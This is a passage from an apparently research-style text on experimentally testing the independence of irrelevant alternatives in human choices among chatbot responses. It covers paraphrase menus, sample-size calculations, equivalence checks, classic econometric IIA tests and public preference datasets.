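A fifth menu could have soup, reworded soup and chicken. Full substitution predicts that the odds of choosing soup over chicken are 1/2 on this menu and 2 on the menu with two chicken answers, while IIA predicts the same odds on both. If adding any third answer helps soup, it should do so on both menus, so comparing them largely cancels out that effect.

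### What would count against the synonym argument

The argument would be seriously weakened if soup's share fell to about a third when the paraphrase was added to the menu, provided the participants read the answers and cared about the dish. It would also be seriously weakened if adding pizza shifted the odds as much as adding the paraphrase, because IIA would then fail for a reason unrelated to synonyms. A share of 42% for soup would be evidence against full substitution but not against the claim that IIA fails.

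To find out whether violations are common, researchers need to draw questions from real chatbot conversations and finalize the list before seeing any choices. The list should include some questions where the argument looks weak, such as requests for jokes or condolence messages.

The average shift can hide violations that go in opposite directions, as it did for the Qwen model. To avoid this, Rajput and colleagues squared each shift. Random noise also makes squares positive, so they ran every menu twice, estimated the noise from the difference between the two runs, and subtracted it. Researchers studying people could do the same by splitting each menu's participants into two random halves.

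### How many people it takes

With n people per menu, the estimated log-odds of A over B have a variance of about

(1/P(A) + 1/P(B)) / n.

If soup and chicken tie on the menu of two, this is 4/n. On the menu of three it is 6/n, both under dilution (a third each) and under full substitution (a half, a quarter and a quarter). The variance of the pair shift is the sum, 10/n. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% significance level, the shift must be about 2.8 times its standard error, so

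n = 2.8² × 10 / shift².

For a shift of ln 2, this gives about 163 people per menu. For intermediate shifts, the 10 becomes about 9.9.

| Pair shift | When it would occur | People per menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Full substitution | 163 |
| 0.53 | λ = 0.23, as for Jev | about 270 |
| 0.35 | λ = 0.5 | about 640 |
| 0.19 | λ = 0.73, as for versions of a model in Chatbot Arena | about 2,200 |
| 0.10 | λ = 0.86 | about 7,800 |

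Seshadri and Ugander recount that Luce considered a test like this, comparing the odds between two options on a menu of two and a menu of three, and that a rough calculation suggested it would take thousands of choices. That is right for measuring the odds precisely, since estimating the pair shift with a standard error of 0.05 takes 4,000 people per menu. Testing the synonym argument takes fewer people because the predicted shift is so large.

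Evidence in favour of IIA would also require many participants, because a small study that finds no significant shift may have missed one. Rajput and colleagues decided in advance that, for Jev, the data would support Luce's axiom only if the 90% confidence interval for the pair shift lay within ±0.1 and the pooled shift was consistent with dilution. Even if the true pair shift is zero, a study needs about 8,600 people per menu to have an 80% chance of meeting the first condition.

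The number of people needed depends heavily on how evenly matched the answers are and which menus are compared. If soup beats chicken by 90 to 10 instead of tying with it, detecting full substitution takes about 530 people per menu instead of 163. Comparing the menu with two chicken answers to the menu with two soup answers takes about 50 people per menu, because full substitution shifts the odds between those menus by a factor of four.

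### Certifying that two messages are equivalent

IIA makes a prediction for any three messages, so refuting it doesn't require proof that two of them are equivalent. That proof matters for explaining the failure. It can't come from the choices on the menu of three, because defining equivalent messages as those that substitute for each other there would make the synonym argument true by definition. Three other checks avoid this circularity:

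1. **Meaning:** judges who don't know the purpose of the study say whether two answers give the same advice. Some of the pairs they see should differ in a small but real way, such as the cooking time, to check that the judges read closely.
2. **Direct choice:** a separate group chooses between the two wordings alone. The split should be close to even in every subgroup, including people who prefer soup.
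3. **Results against other messages:** the two wordings get the same share against soup, and against several other dishes.

The second check needs subgroups because an even split overall doesn't show that individuals are indifferent. If a study recruited equal numbers of British and American participants, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" might tie even though almost everyone preferred the familiar name. Asking the same people again a few days later also helps, since an indifferent person should switch wordings about half the time.

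Two messages can pass the first check and fail the second if their tone differs. Tripathi and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of responses, then rewrote the rejected response in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, but when they scored each response separately, only about 9% of preferences flipped. People may react differently from AI judges, but a paraphrase should still match the original's tone and length. A forced choice between the two is probably a more sensitive check than separate ratings.

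Certifying equivalence can require more participants than the main experiment. If the true split is exactly even, it takes about 860 people to have an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%, and each subgroup needs the same number. With a long list of questions, it is more practical to pool the results across questions and certify the method of rewording.

### Guessing, position and unnoticed duplicates

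People who click at random satisfy IIA, so they make substitution harder to detect but can't make it appear where there is none. If everyone else substitutes fully, the number of people needed per menu rises from 163 to about 200 when a tenth of participants click at random, and to about 610 when half do. An extra menu with one nonsensical answer gives a rough estimate of how many people do this. If 3% of people pick the nonsensical answer from a menu of three, about 9% are clicking at random.

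Researchers should screen for attention before they assign the menus. If they remove participants afterwards based on their answers, the groups that saw different menus may no longer be comparable. Screening can also change whose preferences the study measures. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets, average ratings changed by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

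Showing the answers in a fixed order can create a false violation of IIA, which shuffling the order prevents. Suppose a tenth of people always choose the last answer and everyone else satisfies IIA. If the order is always soup, chicken, reworded chicken, these people choose chicken on the menu of two and reworded chicken on the menu of three. The odds of soup over chicken are then 45 to 55 on the first menu and 30 to 30 on the second, a pair shift of 0.20.

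Some participants won't notice that two answers recommend the same dish. Wu found that most annotators who were shown the wrong response as their own choice didn't report it, so we shouldn't assume that people keep all the answers in mind. Substitution doesn't depend on noticing, because someone who wants soup and judges each answer by its dish will reject both chicken answers either way. But people who do notice might take the repetition as a recommendation, or find it annoying. To measure the effect of noticing, researchers could warn a random half of the participants that two answers may say the same thing. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed is less useful, because those who did probably also read more carefully.

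### Menus chosen to suit the chooser

Assigning menus at random matters even more than randomizing order. Tomlinson and colleagues show that pooled choices reflect the population's average choice probabilities if the menus don't depend on the chooser, or if everyone has the same preferences. They also prove that if neither condition holds, pooled choices can show any pattern, even when everyone follows the logit model.

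If a website picks menus to suit its users, researchers can partly correct for this by weighting each choice by one over the probability that such a user would see that menu. In the earlier example, the website offered "goldfish" to 20 of 100 dog lovers and 80 of 100 cat lovers. Among people who saw it, each dog lover gets a weight of 5 and each cat lover a weight of 1.25, so each group counts as 100 people and the odds of "dog" over "cat" return to 1. This correction only works if the researchers have the user data that the website used to pick menus.

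Two surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops illustrate how a link between people's preferences and the options they have can look like a violation of IIA. Researchers often use these surveys to demonstrate violations. In both, the share of one form of transport was higher when another was also available, which no mixture of logit choosers could produce if the menus were unrelated to people's preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues found that a model in which options affect each other's appeal fitted significantly better than the plain logit model, but the advantage was no longer significant once both models included information about the travellers. They conclude that the apparent effects probably arose because different travellers had different options. In Expedia's hotel booking data, however, the effects remained significant after the same kind of correction.

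### Repeated choices by one person

Randomizing which messages people choose from can show that their pooled choices violate IIA, but a mixture of people who each satisfy IIA might explain the violation. Repeated choices from each person limit how much such a mixture can explain.

Let a be the probability that a particular person picks soup over chicken. If this person satisfies IIA and both chicken answers are equally strong, soup's probability falls to

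a / (2 − a)

when the paraphrase joins the menu. Someone who always picks soup still does so, and someone who picks it half the time now picks it a third of the time. Differences between people can therefore keep soup's pooled share close to a half only if most people have firm preferences, and asking them the same question again shows whether they do.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose people were equally consistent when choosing between soup and chicken, with an even split overall and no ties. Everyone might pick their favourite 80% of the time, or 36% of people might always pick the same dish while the rest choose at random. If each person satisfies IIA, soup's pooled share on the menu of three must be between about 38% and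 40% for any mixture of people that fits these figures.

| Assumption | Soup's share with reworded chicken on the menu |
|---|---|
| Pooled choices satisfy IIA | 33% |
| Each person's choices satisfy IIA | 38% to 40% |
| Each person substitutes fully | 50% |

If soup got 50%, at least some people must violate IIA. The calculation assumes that each person's repeated choices are independent, so those choices should be made days apart. People who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, which would make the range in the second row too high. Ten people are also too few to estimate how consistent people are in general.

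Researchers who can't ask people twice have to rely on pooled choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) develops a test of random choice models for this situation that allows people's preferences to differ. Such a test can show that individuals violate IIA only if no mixture of logit choosers could produce the pooled choices. For example, no such mixture could make a message's share rise when another message is added to the menu.

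### Tests that need only one menu

Economists and sociologists often have choices from only one menu, such as the candidates in an election, together with information about the people who chose. The most widely used test for such data, which Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984, has three steps:

1. Fit a logit model in which the scores depend on characteristics such as age and income.
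2. Remove everyone who chose one particular option, and refit the model to the remaining people and options.
3. Compare the two sets of coefficients. If the logit model is correct, they should differ only by chance.

Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao proposed a variant in 1985. It randomly splits the sample in half, fits the full model to each half, and averages the two sets of coefficients with weights of about 0.71 and 0.29. It then removes one option from the second half, refits the model, and checks whether the new coefficients fit the remaining choices much better than the averaged ones do.

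Paul Allison concluded that either test can show that a logit model is wrong, but only through the model's assumptions about how characteristics affect choices. As he writes for Statistical Horizons, removing the people who voted for Ross Perot in the 1992 US presidential election doesn't show how everyone else would have voted if Perot hadn't been on the ballot. If the model has a separate parameter for every combination of characteristics, the two sets of coefficients are always identical and no test is possible.

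Suppose people choose among a soup answer, a chicken answer and a reworded version of the chicken answer. Soup gets 50% and each chicken answer gets 25%, so soup leads the original chicken answer by two to one. Removing the people who picked the reworded answer leaves that ratio unchanged. A test that compares the ratios before and after the removal will therefore find no violation of independence, even if soup and the original chicken answer tie when people see only those two.

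The tests also perform poorly on the data they were designed for. In *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, Fok and Paap (2019) simulated choices among four options, using both a logit model and models that violate IIA. They compared the two tests with one of their own, which checks whether a single set of coefficients can account for the choices within every pair of options. The table shows how often each test rejected the logit model with 1,000 choosers at the 5% level. The last two columns are corrected for false alarms, so a test that can't detect violations would reject 5% of the time.

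| Test | False alarms | Detects nested logit | Detects a mixture of tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman–McFadden | 15% | 25% | 7% |
| Small–Hsiao | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fok and Paap's test | 5% | 80% | 16% |

The last column matters most for the synonym argument, which relies on people having different tastes. Even the new test usually misses a mixture of tastes with 1,000 people, and it detects one about two thirds of the time with 10,000.

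The Hausman–McFadden statistic can be negative, which should be impossible because it is meant to be a squared difference divided by a variance. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 276 published studies that used it, and 16.2% of the values they reported were negative. Most researchers who got a negative value took it as support for IIA. Vijverberg traced the problem to the usual formula for the variance of the refitted coefficients. The formula treats the people who remain after step 2 as a fixed group, although in a new sample different people would have chosen the removed option. With a corrected formula, the statistic behaves much more as it should.

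In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) simulated three common tests and found that the tests' reliability depended on the structure of the data. They concluded that tests based on removing options are "unsatisfactory for applied work". A non-significant result from one of these tests is therefore very weak evidence for IIA.

### Why testing every menu is impractical

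IIA covers every menu that can be formed from a set of messages, so a fully general test would have to detect a violation on any of them. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the minimum number of choices for such a test grows exponentially with the number of messages. In their formula, going from 10 messages to 30 multiplies the minimum by about 670, compared with 3 for a test that covers only pairs.

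This is because IIA can fail in so many ways. A single unusual share on a single menu violates it, and a general test has to allow for every such possibility. The soup and chicken experiment avoids this problem by testing for one shift, predicted in advance, on a few small menus. It does not test for violations on other menus.

The same paper shows which collections of menus can test IIA. If you draw a line from each message to every menu it appears on, and the lines form no closed loop, any set of choice probabilities on those menus is consistent with IIA. Two menus that both contain soup and chicken form a loop. So do the three pairs made from three messages, which is why the product rule can test IIA with pairs alone. Most preference data contain few loops or none, because a language model writes new responses for each menu. Such data can't test IIA for individual messages, no matter how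 many choices they contain.

### What rankings can show

Some projects ask annotators to rank four to nine responses from one menu, which gives more information than a single choice. The Plackett–Luce model implies that, among people who rank a given message first, the odds between any two remaining messages for second place are the same as the odds between them in everyone's first choices.

Rankings from a single menu can decisively contradict the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose 400 people from the two-group population rank "dog", "cat" and "feline". "Dog" comes first for 200 people, and "cat" and "feline" come first for 100 each. Because "dog" comes first twice as often as "cat", the model predicts that about 67 of the 100 people who rank "feline" first will put "dog" second. In this population, all 100 put "cat" second.

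To draw a conclusion about IIA, we also need to know what people would choose if "feline" weren't on the menu. Rankings of all three messages can tell us this only if seeing "feline" doesn't affect how people compare "dog" with "cat". Half of the 400 people rank "dog" above "cat". If they would also split evenly on a menu of just those two, adding "feline" doubles the odds of "dog" over "cat". But suppose that seeing two words for cat makes a fifth of the dog lovers think fondly of cats, and they rank both words above "dog". The rankings then put "cat" above "dog" by 240 to 160, although the same people would split evenly if they saw only those two words. Showing people the pair alone can test whether the third message affects the comparison.

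Extracted pairs also exaggerate the amount of evidence. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which never contradict each other, even if the annotator ordered the responses at random. Pairs extracted from single choices need the same caution. One analysis in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 choices among four responses into 9,432 pairs, in which the chosen response beats each of the other three. This makes the data easier to compare with ordinary pairwise datasets, but none of the pairs came from a choice between only two responses.

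### Public data from longer menus

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, which appears to be the largest public collection of human choices among three or more messages. It has more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Each person chose among four responses, so the data include no choices between just two of them. If people given the same prompt saw different sets of four with some responses in common, a researcher could still compare the odds of choosing one shared response over another across those sets. Ten people per prompt are too few to estimate these odds for each prompt separately, so the analysis would have to pool many prompts.

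The responses are also unsuitable because the researchers deliberately made them different. They had found that responses sampled independently, even from 21 language models, express a narrow range of values. For the first turn of each conversation, they therefore asked one model to write three responses with diverse values, and added one ordinary response. This is sensible for learning what people want, but it removes most of the near-equivalent messages needed to test the synonym argument. The narrow range they found suggests that near-equivalents are common in ordinary menus. PRISM, an earlier dataset, uses those 21 models but has only one annotator per prompt.

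In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best text from menus of four, and released some of the choices. The texts on a training menu often came from a single model, so many were similar. But only 5% of the menus went to five people, and the rest went to one. The choices were also noisy. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and with the hired annotators 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

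To compare two finished models, Ziegler and colleagues used either one text from each or two texts from each. The menus differ in length, but they can't distinguish dilution from full substitution, because each model's total share stays the same under either account when both models have the same number of texts, as with Yellott's identical servings of coffee, tea and milk. Menus with one text from the first model and two from the second would have distinguished the two accounts.

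None of these datasets adds a paraphrase to the menu for some people and not for others, as the experiment requires. The prompts in Community Alignment would still make a good starting point, because they come with responses that people disagree about. Researchers could take two popular responses to each prompt, write a paraphrase of one, and randomly assign new participants to see the two responses with or without the paraphrase. The original participants shouldn't serve as the comparison group, because they chose from different menus and may differ from the new participants in other ways.
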